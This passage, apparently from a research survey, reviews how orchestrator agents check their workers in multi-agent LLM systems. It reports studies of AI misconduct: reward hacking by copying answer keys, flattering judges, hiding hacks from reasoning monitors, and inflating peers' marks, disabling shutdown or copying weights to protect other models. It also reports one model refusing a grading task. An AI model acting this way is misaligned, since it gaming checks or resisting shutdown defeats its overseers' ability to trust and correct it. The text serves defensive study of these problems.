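SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues' test of ten orchestrators, hides part of each task's material from the orchestrator, so the orchestrator has to rely on what its workers return. A judge model scored how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Scores for combining the results were consistently the lowest of the three, and were especially low for weaker models.

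The combining score fell furthest on the two kinds of task chosen to test it: writing a long survey article from several workers' drafts, and filling in a table from their web searches. The table below gives each orchestrator's accuracy on these two and its average over all eight kinds.

| Orchestrator | Survey articles | Web-search tables | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.19 | 38.67 | 50.49 |
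| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.74 | 31.67 | 43.51 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.83 | 35.20 | 40.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.58 | 30.36 | 40.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.56 | 29.32 | 40.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.73 | 29.56 | 38.63 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 32.19 | 29.87 | 35.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.50 | 19.05 | 33.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.67 | 12.05 | 32.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.93 | 11.32 | 25.15 |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on six of the eight kinds of task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it by more than ten points on survey articles. Kimi K2.5 was near the middle of the group on articles but second to last on tables, so an orchestrator that merges prose well may be poor at merging facts.

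Accuracy alone doesn't show how well an orchestrator judges its workers, because a bad table may also come from a poor division of the work or from weak workers. The process scores separate these causes better, but they are another model's ratings. SwarmBench also planted no shortcuts, so it doesn't directly measure whether orchestrators notice gamed results. If they struggle to combine honest partial results, though, there is reason to doubt that they would notice a gamed one.

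### How often verification fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known count of failures in multi-agent systems, separates missing checks from incorrect ones. Its list of 14 failure types, called MAST, came from a study of 150 run records done with the help of human experts. A model then applied the list to 1,642 records from seven systems.

Cemri and colleagues attributed 8.2% of failures in multi-agent LLM systems to missing or incomplete verification, 9.1% to incorrect verification, and 6.2% to stopping too early. Together these account for almost a quarter of the failures, and incorrect checks were at least as common as missing or incomplete ones. They also found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, and that adding a check against the overall goal raised task success by 15.6% in one case.

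The systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. They are also shares of only the failures that the annotators recognised, which might not include C's lookup table if it passed every test and nobody looked further.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Its own list of failures, for agents that keep their information private from each other, includes "delegation without integration", in which the orchestrator assigns work but doesn't use the results. The closest type in MAST is ignoring another agent's input. In the billing job, for example, A might report that C's file contains the test answers, and the orchestrator might deliver the program anyway.

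### Trusting the name on the label

In Hu and colleagues' study, an inflated pass rate misled orchestrators into giving extra jobs to a hacking coder. Mao and colleagues test a different source of misplaced trust, the worker's displayed identity. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations. In one situation, a user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool whose script deletes every cache folder.

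The orchestrator cannot change any files itself. It has four workers to choose from, and depending on the task it must consult at least one, exactly two or all four. The worker with the risky goal has private instructions to overlook the danger, carry out the attack or seek more authority. The orchestrator sees a list of the workers that displays their identities in one of seven ways:

- no identity at all;
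- each worker's true model name, or exchanged names;
- its true tier (frontier or cheaper), or the reverse;
- whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, shown truthfully or reversed.

In the cleaning-tool example, the list swapped the workers' model families. A worker from another developer was listed as a member of the orchestrator's family and got permission to run the tool, while the worker that actually belonged to that family only inspected the script. Another worker checked the action after the deletion, and the orchestrator still treated the task as a success.

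Eight orchestrators produced 27,826 valid runs under the three harnesses. A judge model scored the runs on eight measures, where higher scores are worse.

| What the measure covers | Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' answers | Response task failure | Answers that fail at the task |
| Workers' answers | Response safety risk | Dangerous answers |
| Orchestration | Identity authority severity | Trusting a worker with work, checking or execution without support |
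| Orchestration | Security awareness failure | Missing a risk or its spread |
| Orchestration | Verification failure | Checking too late, checking the wrong thing or not checking |
| Orchestration | Evidence inertia | Leaving trust unchanged after new evidence |
| Outcome | Terminal harm | Damage at the end of the run |
| Outcome | Task utility loss | Loss of the result the user wanted |

A ninth figure, the captured authority rate, covers only runs in which another worker contradicted the risky one. It is the share of those runs in which the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice or let the risky worker act. The results below are for OpenCode, the only harness that ran all eight orchestrators.

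| Orchestrator | Verification failure | Evidence inertia | Terminal harm | Captured authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.5 | 9.3 | 20.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.4 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 92.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 17.9 | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 86.1 |
| Minimax-M3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
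| Minimax-M2.5 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 76.0 |

In every family, the cheaper model revised its trust less readily than the frontier model did. The two Kimi models ended with the least damage, but they had the highest rates of captured authority, and their verification scores were about twice as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test that checked only the final state of the files would have ranked them first despite their poor judgement.

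The captured authority rate averaged 72.0% across all 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, but that figure is probably based on a small part of the data. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a risky worker kept its authority after being contradicted. If the rate counts those same runs, it covers only about 1,000 of the nearly 28,000 runs, an average of about 66 per combination, and Kimi K2.6's rate of 100% may come from very few.

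When the orchestrators could choose how many workers to consult, they had no evidence contradicting any answer in 73.2% of tasks. Consulting all four workers lowered this to 48.8%. The orchestrators never reassigned work without contradicting evidence. They also showed poor judgement when they consulted all four workers. When at least one answer recommended a dangerous action, a safer one was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

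The risk also spread less often when a correction led the orchestrator to revise its trust before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when the revision came afterwards (56.5%). Only 3.9% of the dangerous actions that workers completed ended in recovery, so revising trust later did little to restore files that were already lost.

### What changing the label did

The next table compares truthful labels with altered ones. Each figure is a percentage of tasks.

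| Altered label | What happened | True label (%) | Altered label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtained the risky answer | 25.9 | 74.6 |
| Family | The risky worker received some of the work | 62.3 | 77.7 |
| Family | The risky answer governed what the team did | 18.1 | 25.3 |
| Model | The risky worker received some of the work | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| Tier | The orchestrator called the risky worker first | 12.3 | 33.9 |
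| Tier | The risky worker carried out the action | 14.6 | 18.5 |

Labels strongly affected which workers the orchestrator asked, but had less effect on what the team finally did. Reversing the families nearly tripled the chance of obtaining the risky answer, but raised the chance of acting on it by only about seven percentage points.

Mao and colleagues attribute these differences to the label alone, but the models behind the labels also varied. They came in four line-ups, such as four copies of the orchestrator's model, or one copy and three models from other developers. Seven displays, three risky goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, and each situation has 63 tasks, so each combination appears with only one line-up in a given situation. In the paper's worked examples, the line-up changes along with the label. Unless the design balances the line-ups across situations,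 part of the difference may come from the models.

Hiding identities offers some further evidence, though only for Minimax-M3. It improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures under three harnesses), but final harm rose slightly under two harnesses. Proving to the orchestrator that identities were genuine raised final harm under all three. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the proof making the label more credible without making the worker any safer.

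In the billing job, the orchestrator would still need to read the code, because C's lookup table is equally useless whether the roster lists C as a frontier model or a cheap one. However, the risky workers in this study had planted goals, and their advice often contained visible warning signs, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. C's code passes its tests, so an orchestrator might find its flaw harder to recognise than TrustFork's attacks.

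In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) hid the orchestrator from its workers and reports that hidden orchestrators showed "dissociation", even though their teams' code reviews remained faultless. The experiment can't support conclusions about how orchestrators judge workers. The dissociation score combines keyword counts with the share of private writing, and the hidden orchestrator's prompt stated that team members couldn't directly see what it said. That statement alone could make it speak less and write more in private.

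The reviews are uninformative too, because every team found at least one planted error, so the conditions did not differ on this measure. The same keyword scoring also produced hits, though fewer, in all 60 reviews of documents without planted errors.

### Do orchestrators favour their own family?

In TrustFork's two mixed line-ups, each with four workers, the worker from the orchestrator's true family received 46.4% and 44.7% of the tasks, compared with an even share of 25%.

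This may be a preference for models from the orchestrator's own family, but the orchestrators could also be calling whichever worker is listed first. The paper's notation puts the same-family worker first in both sets of workers. If the orchestrators saw the workers in that order, either explanation would fit, and the researchers would need to shuffle the list to tell them apart.

The finding also concerns how orchestrators assign work, often before they have seen any results, so it doesn't show that they judge output from their own model family more generously. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. When a worker from the same family contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still preferred that answer in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. Assuming that "same family" here means the orchestrator's own, orchestrators gave more work to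 models from their own family but were less likely to accept their corrections.

Mao and colleagues don't establish why, but a different model may be more likely than a similar one to raise objections the orchestrator hasn't already considered. In a team made up entirely of copies of one model, the orchestrator has no other model family to treat unfairly, and shared blind spots are the greater danger.

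### Recognising poor work and passing it

An orchestrator can have the evidence, understand it and still give the wrong verdict. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 ICML paper by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, studied this by having models act as evaluators.

In one scenario, the model scores 20 of another agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the other agent will be shut down if its score is below a threshold. The researchers chose outputs that should fail. In another, the model summarises a year of a company's finances and grades the agent that managed them from A to C. The company lost money steadily, so under the guidelines the grade should be a C, which triggers a shutdown. In both scenarios the model can protect the other agent by inflating the mark, but it isn't instructed to.

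The researchers mainly varied the relationship between the two agents, through a record of past collaboration that gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They also varied how the model learned of this record: from a company file it came across during the task, from the file and its prompt, or from a stored memory. Further scenarios tested whether the model would switch off the shutdown mechanism, copy the peer's weights to another server, or behave well only when it thought somebody was watching.

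The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.2, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. All eight protected their peers in at least some scenarios. They protected even uncooperative peers, and protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%.

The highest rates came from tampering rather than grading. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Neither figure measures how often an evaluator would raise a worker's marks.

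The models' written reasoning is better evidence that some inflated marks were deliberate. The researchers gave the models a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, noting that this would lift the peer above the threshold. A clearer summary of the peer's work would not have changed those marks.

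Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the work ungraded, but a human can see it and assign another evaluator, whereas an inflated mark looks like an ordinary pass.

In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* put four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in charge of shutdown decisions. The models differed in kind as well as degree, with three profiles of behaviour: strategic override, refusal on moral grounds and full compliance. The full compliance profile shows that not every model protects a peer whenever it can. The presence of a peer alone also raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

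### What the replication found

An independent replication ran the experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer relationship. It tested only behaviours with statistically significant results in the original paper. In most scenarios, models again protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures.

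Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran it with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model behind the service. Gemini's 99.7% is therefore a poor estimate of its current behavior.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not protect the human significantly more or less than the AI. A judge model that read only the evaluators' reports identified the subject as a person at least 99.8% of the time, so the evaluators had registered the change. But with 50 runs per condition, a single comparison can miss a difference of almost 20 percentage points, so the result rules out only a large gap.

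Among five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, larger ones tended to protect peers less, but the rate did not fall with every increase in size. The smallest model often failed to look up its history with the peer, so the replicators added a reminder to the task. This raised the share of runs in which the model looked up the history from about 46% to 99%.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce peer protection. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, 99% of its reasoning texts acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A model classified these texts, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but the result is consistent with Kimi K2.5 having understood its task.

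### Loyalty, reluctance to harm or an artefact

Researchers don't know why models do this. One explanation is loyalty to the peer, which would explain why models protect agents more when those agents have a good record of cooperation. The human comparison is evidence against a loyalty specific to AI, but models could still have a more general loyalty to colleagues, because the human employees had the same histories.

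A general reluctance to cause harm would explain why models also protected humans and uncooperative agents. Safety training teaches models to avoid hurting people, and they may extend that lesson to any subject that stands to lose something. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals fit this explanation well, but the inflated marks are harder to explain this way, since a model that objected to the shutdown could have said so, as Haiku did. Reluctance to harm also doesn't explain why models gave more protection to subjects with a better history, unless that history made the subjects more sympathetic.

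The behaviour could also be an artefact of the scenario. The model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it finds a numerical trust score for its colleague and information that an honest mark will end that colleague's existence. Stories with these elements often end in a rescue, and the model may be continuing that pattern. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found that models' earlier attempts to prevent their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of a goal, and that the attempts almost disappeared without such wording.

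Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied a peer's weights when it ran in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use for real work. That answers the objection that the software was artificial, but the scenario was the same. A trust score can be a strong hint even if the prompt never mentions a goal.

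An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the poor outputs fixed and varying whether a low mark leads to shutdown, a temporary pause, a second attempt or nothing. If models inflate marks because they are reluctant to cause harm, inflation should shrink as the consequence becomes less severe. If they do it out of loyalty, they might protect a friend's reputation even when nothing else is at stake. If the scenario causes the inflation, replacing the trust score and the fictional company with an ordinary work log should remove most of it.

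In everyday orchestration, sending C's lookup table back for another attempt doesn't shut C down, so an orchestrator might readily reject the table but still inflate C's mark if a low one would remove C from the team. Developers could guard against that by having one agent grade the work without knowing the consequences and leaving removal to a separate rule or a human. The published experiments tie a low mark to a shutdown or a dismissal, so they don't show how much that separation would help or how often the problem arises without it.

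## Which checks catch gamed work before it is accepted?

Even an orchestrator that isn't trying to protect C needs evidence that the lookup table isn't a real currency conversion. It can run tests that C has never seen, apply fixed rules to the submission, check whether a worker used the evidence it cites, have another model judge the work, or read the worker's reasoning. Any of these checks can accept gamed work (a false accept) or reject genuine work (a false reject).

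### Hidden tests and second evaluators

The visible tests give A's conversion and C's table the same score. Wang and colleagues attribute such ties to compression, in which an evaluator reduces many properties of an output to one number, so very different outputs can score alike. A second evaluator helps if it separates outputs that the first scored alike. Hidden tests, which the developer runs only after the worker has finished, catch C's trick because C's table fails on the new amounts.

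*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) on 154 hard programming problems, with 30% of each problem's tests hidden (at most ten). Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were hacks, three used methods that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Each of the four honest attempts failed only one hidden test, so a single failure is weak evidence of hacking.

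Hidden tests can miss gamed work when they are incomplete or faulty. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions also passed the hidden tests because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected some correct answers, and on those problems each agent produced one hack that passed all the tests.

What the second evaluator catches also depends on how it differs from the first. Hidden tests that use the original tool would catch C's table but could miss a rewritten test report. The strict evaluator in Hu and colleagues' study would catch the rewritten report but could miss the table.

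### Fixed checks that a model cannot overrule

A fixed check is an ordinary program that applies a rule, such as "reject any submission that changes the test file". *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using such checks in a system that improves other agents' prompts. Most of those agents reviewed contracts and compliance documents. The system proposed changes to an agent's prompt, scored the agent on test cases, often with a judge model, and kept the changes that raised the score.

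In early runs, agents found stored results containing the expected answers and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on one set of cases, compared with 68.1% without tools or file access. Another prompt change led the agent to pack each explanation with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

In the redesigned system, the orchestrator has three workers: one diagnoses failures, one drafts a change to the prompt, and one, called the Teacher, grades the draft. Only the orchestrator can use tools, read files or apply a change, so no worker can open an answer key or apply its own proposal. The workers start afresh in each round and see only the text that the orchestrator passes to them.

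Before the Teacher sees a draft, a program makes four checks:

- The draft adds no more than a set number of examples.
- It edits no more than a set number of instructions.
- It doesn't tell the agent to read files, browse the web or run commands.
- The changed prompt still parses and asks for the same output format.

A draft that fails any check goes back for revision, even if the Teacher approves it. If the draft passes the checks and the Teacher approves it, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the test cases and keeps it only if the pass rate has not fallen.

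Over about fifty rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that had passed all four checks and the Teacher but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only the rerun revealed these drops. But the rerun relies on the same score, so it would probably have kept the change that flattered the judge, since that change raised the pass rate.

The other seven events are weaker evidence for the checks. Three were drafts that told the agent to use tools. Two were drafts with too many examples, but these may have been false rejects, because the workers' instructions allowed up to three examples and the program allowed only one. One draft replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. Wahi counts it among the events the checks stopped, but elsewhere says that an early version of the system accepted it and a human audit found it.

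The last event came from a canary, a test case that no honest agent can pass. One of the contract cases happened to require the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that had copied the stored answers passed it, which exposed the copying. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases and audits any perfect score.

A canary can reveal a leaked answer key even if nobody knows how it leaked. In the billing job, the canary could be a hidden test with a deliberately wrong expected amount. Putting it among the visible tests would be riskier, because Gabor and colleagues found far more hacking on problems with faulty tests. A worker could escape detection by deliberately failing the canary, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

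### Checking that a worker used its evidence

Research tasks need a different check. Suppose the orchestrator asks B to find the law behind a discount rule, and B runs a search, ignores the results, answers from memory and cites a page it didn't use. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They used a three-part reward to train a research agent to avoid it.

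The first part checks citations. Every retrieved passage gets an ID. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, which IDs it relied on. A program awards +1 if the statement is correctly formatted, its verdict matches its citations, and the cited IDs exist. Otherwise it awards −1.

The second part tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the passage. The trainer replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures the change in the probability that the agent calls the result helpful:

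R_use = s × (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability of "yes" with the original text, and q′ is the probability with the altered text. If the agent had said yes, s is −1, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7 and no change earns nothing. If the agent had said no, the trainer instead inserts a plausible, relevant passage and s is +1, so the agent earns reward if the probability of "yes" rises.

The third part scores the final answer. Early in training, this score depends mostly on whether a judge model finds that the cited passages support the answer. As the agent improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the agent breaks the required format.

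Ma and colleagues compared their agent with DeepResearcher, a training method that rewards only the format and the final answer. With the same tools, their agent scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher on seven sets of questions, as marked by a judge model. DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and rarely opened the pages it found, while their agent spread its calls more evenly.

In another test, the researchers replaced a tool's output with the single word "content". DeepResearcher claimed to have found the information, while the new agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool.

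These results are encouraging but indirect, because Ma and colleagues don't report how often either agent ignored its evidence. The higher scores could have other causes, such as the initial training on worked examples from GPT-5, which they don't mention giving to DeepResearcher. The altered-text test also measures the agent's verdict on a passage, not its answer, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory. Since the inserted passages only had to be plausible, the reward doesn't teach the agent to tell true evidence from false.

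An orchestrator could try something similar on finished work by replacing B's cited page and asking B to repeat its last step. An unchanged answer would suggest that B had cited the page without using it, though B might also have had a second good source. Ma and colleagues trained single agents and did not test this use.

### A model as verifier

An orchestrator can use a verifier model to check things that fixed rules can't test, such as whether a summary is fair or a piece of code is a genuine attempt. It gives the verifier the submission and perhaps the log of how the worker produced it.

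*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models as detectors on about 5,000 labelled examples of hacked and clean work. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean examples. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3% of them.

The examples most like a worker's log, in which an agent uses tools over many turns, were harder to judge. The four strongest models that completed the whole test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on them, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These examples also differed from the others in length, task and type of hack, so tool use may not be the only reason.

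Other results vary even more widely. In Gabor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 read each problem and the final code. It wrongly flagged about 1% of submissions and missed 2 of 12 hacks. Both missed hacks involved a problem with a faulty test. The researchers note that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found the same miss rate on its own, more complex tasks, but a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

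*BenchShield* (2026) reports that a model given only the task, the agent's log and the outcome did worse than chance, missing 65% of hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of clean runs. These rates are rough because the sample had only 40 runs. The paper's explanation is that a log contains what the agent tried but not whether the attempt affected the score.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) compared models and rules on the same work. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. Of 60 runs, 14 contained one of these exploits and 35 were honest failures.

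| Check | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a list of the two exploits | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a general definition of manipulation | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the general definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini and the rules together | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the small verifier either too suspicious or too trusting. The rules caught every exploit, but this is less impressive than it looks because the rules encode nearly the same definitions that Kezendirane used to label the exploits.

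Both methods missed a third exploit, in which an agent adds easy orders to its list and completes them, which raises the fraction complete without finishing the assigned work. The rules do not cover this, and Gemini flagged none of 30 cases. It usually described the extra orders accurately, and its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress.

In the follow-up experiment, the small Llama model flagged all 25 gamed cases and none of the 25 honest cases that resembled them. But its explanations described things that had not happened, so its success may not carry over to other exploits. When Kezendirane added a structured summary of each change the agent had made, the model also flagged 15 of the honest cases.

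Rewriting a verifier's instructions may not help much. Wahi spent four rounds refining the criteria for a judge of code quality without improving its agreement with the reference scores, but asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The evidence comes from single runs, and a model calibrated to human scores produced most of the reference scores.

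Polished work can mislead a judge even when the judge can see the evidence. Wahi's judge once gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive programming. A good test result can have a similar effect. The verifiers in Hu and colleagues' study became more lenient when told that all tests had passed.

### What the reasoning gives away

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some openly describe their shortcuts in it. One of Wahi's agents wrote that it had found the expected answer and would output that exact string. Most of the agents in Prasad and colleagues' tests showed signs of recognising the shortcut.

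Experiments with hints gave very different results. Siegel and Turpin, of Scale AI, describe models that learned to follow a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, because training rewarded the suggested answer even when it was wrong. The models then argued for that answer without mentioning the cue. Siegel and Turpin report that ordinary models hid the hack this way "the vast majority of the time". Models trained to acknowledge such cues almost always did so, but they still hacked.

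The type of hack may explain the difference. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, while an agent that copies an answer file has to find the file, open it and use its contents. Those actions may reveal the copying even if the agent's reasoning doesn't.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides some support for this. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious hacked and legitimate runs looked. With the full reasoning, it had a 97% chance of rating a random hack as more suspicious than a random legitimate run. Detection was harder without the reasoning, but the figure was still 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks, which were the hardest to detect.

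Reasoning can also distract a weak verifier. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the same measure fell from 97.7% to 95.0% for Qwen Flash but rose from 77.9% to 84.9% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

An orchestrator can therefore treat a worker's admission as strong evidence of a hack, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the work is honest. The orchestrator should be careful about punishing admissions, since that may teach workers to stop making them.

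### The arithmetic of mistakes and retries

Suppose workers submit 100 solutions, 20 of which are hacks, and a verifier accepts 10% of the hacks and rejects 15% of the genuine solutions. It accepts 2 hacks and 68 genuine solutions, so the share of hacks falls from 20% of submissions to about 3% of accepted work. Of the 30 solutions it rejects, 12 are genuine, so a rejection alone is poor grounds for removing a worker.

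When hacks are rarer, a rejection is even weaker evidence of hacking. If 5 of 100 solutions were hacks, the same verifier would reject about 14 genuine solutions and 4 or 5 hacks, so about three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

Retries change the result again. If a hacker may try ten times and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one hack passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

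The table applies this to the original 100 solutions. It assumes that every rejected worker tries again, that no worker switches between hacking and honest work, and that the verifier's errors are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Hacks accepted (of 20) | Genuine solutions lost (of 80) | Hacks as a share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 6.4% |
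| 10 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 14.0% |

A second attempt recovers about ten genuine solutions and lets in about two more hacks. Attempts after the third recover almost no genuine solutions and create more chances for hacks to be accepted.

The real figure could be higher or lower than 65%. If the verifier always gives the same table the same verdict, resubmitting it ten times gives C no better chance than submitting it once. But if every rejection comes with a reason, C can change whatever the verifier objected to. Wahi's system allows three attempts, and the worker that drafts changes remembers the Teacher's earlier objections. Wahi warns that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be no better, only "better targeted at the Teacher".

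### Why more judges help less than expected

Adding a second verifier reduces the chance that a hack passes from 10% to 1%, if both must accept a submission and their errors are independent. It also reduces the chance that genuine work passes, from 85% to about 72%.

But verifiers often make the same mistakes. If their false accepts have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a hack is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

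With ρ = 0.56, the joint error rate is about 6%, six times the rate for independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A standard formula converts the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

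n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The next table applies it to three panels. The second comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and the third from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

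In Kohli's main test, which asked how two sentences relate logically, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. None of these studies used hacked work, so judges' errors could be more or less correlated on hacks.

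The 10% false-accept rate is an average over many kinds of hack. A verifier built on the worker's own model may share its blind spots, so it could accept far more than 10% of that worker's hacks. It would also tend to repeat the same mistake on every attempt, as would a panel of copies.

The practical effect of sharing a model is less clear. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference in one dataset but a small difference in the opposite direction in another. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4's own hacks were the easiest for the GPT-5.4 verifier to detect.

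A model may also be more lenient toward work it knows it wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines this by changing only whether the prompt presents the work as the model's own. An orchestrator can reduce the risk by leaving the author's identity out of the verifier's prompt.

Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent, since Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Mixing large and small models helped more. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate, since a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

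### Comparing cost, coverage and lost work

Different kinds of checks may be less likely to miss the same gamed work than several models reading the same submission. The table compares the checks. Entries without a source are judgements based on how each method works.

| Check | Cost | Hacks nobody anticipated | Loss of good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Writing thorough tests; running them is usually cheaper than using a model judge | Catches those that fail on new inputs | Rejects honest work with small flaws, which was 4 of 14 flagged submissions for Gabor and colleagues |
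| Fixed checks | Almost nothing to run | Misses them, although a canary can reveal leaked answers | Low if the rules are precise; 1 of 35 honest failures flagged for Kezendirane |
| Rerunning all test cases | About 45 million tokens in one of Wahi's runs | Catches those that lower the score, misses those that raise it | Low unless scores vary by chance |
| Altering the cited evidence | A partial rerun for each altered passage, plus training in Ma and colleagues' version | Covers only evidence that the worker ignored | Not measured |
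| Model verifier | Roughly 10,000 tokens per verdict for Wahi | Catches some; Gemini missed all 30 cases of Kezendirane's third exploit | 2% to 35% of clean work, depending on the model, for Quan and colleagues |
| Reading the reasoning | A longer text for the verifier | Catches those that the worker discloses | Not measured separately |

Wahi runs the fixed checks first, then the Teacher, then the full set of test cases, so a bad draft usually fails before it reaches the check that uses the most resources. For the billing program, the orchestrator could first reject any submission that touches the test files, then run the code on new amounts, and send only what passes both checks to a verifier model. C's table would fail by the second check, before a verifier model had to judge whether it looked honest.

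## Do penalties stop workers from hacking, or teach them to hide it?

A check that rejects C's lookup table protects the billing program, but it doesn't stop C from writing another one. A penalty might, if it makes hacking less rewarding than the alternatives. The incentive is easiest to calculate for a task that C can't solve, because C can then only hack or admit failure.

### When hacking pays

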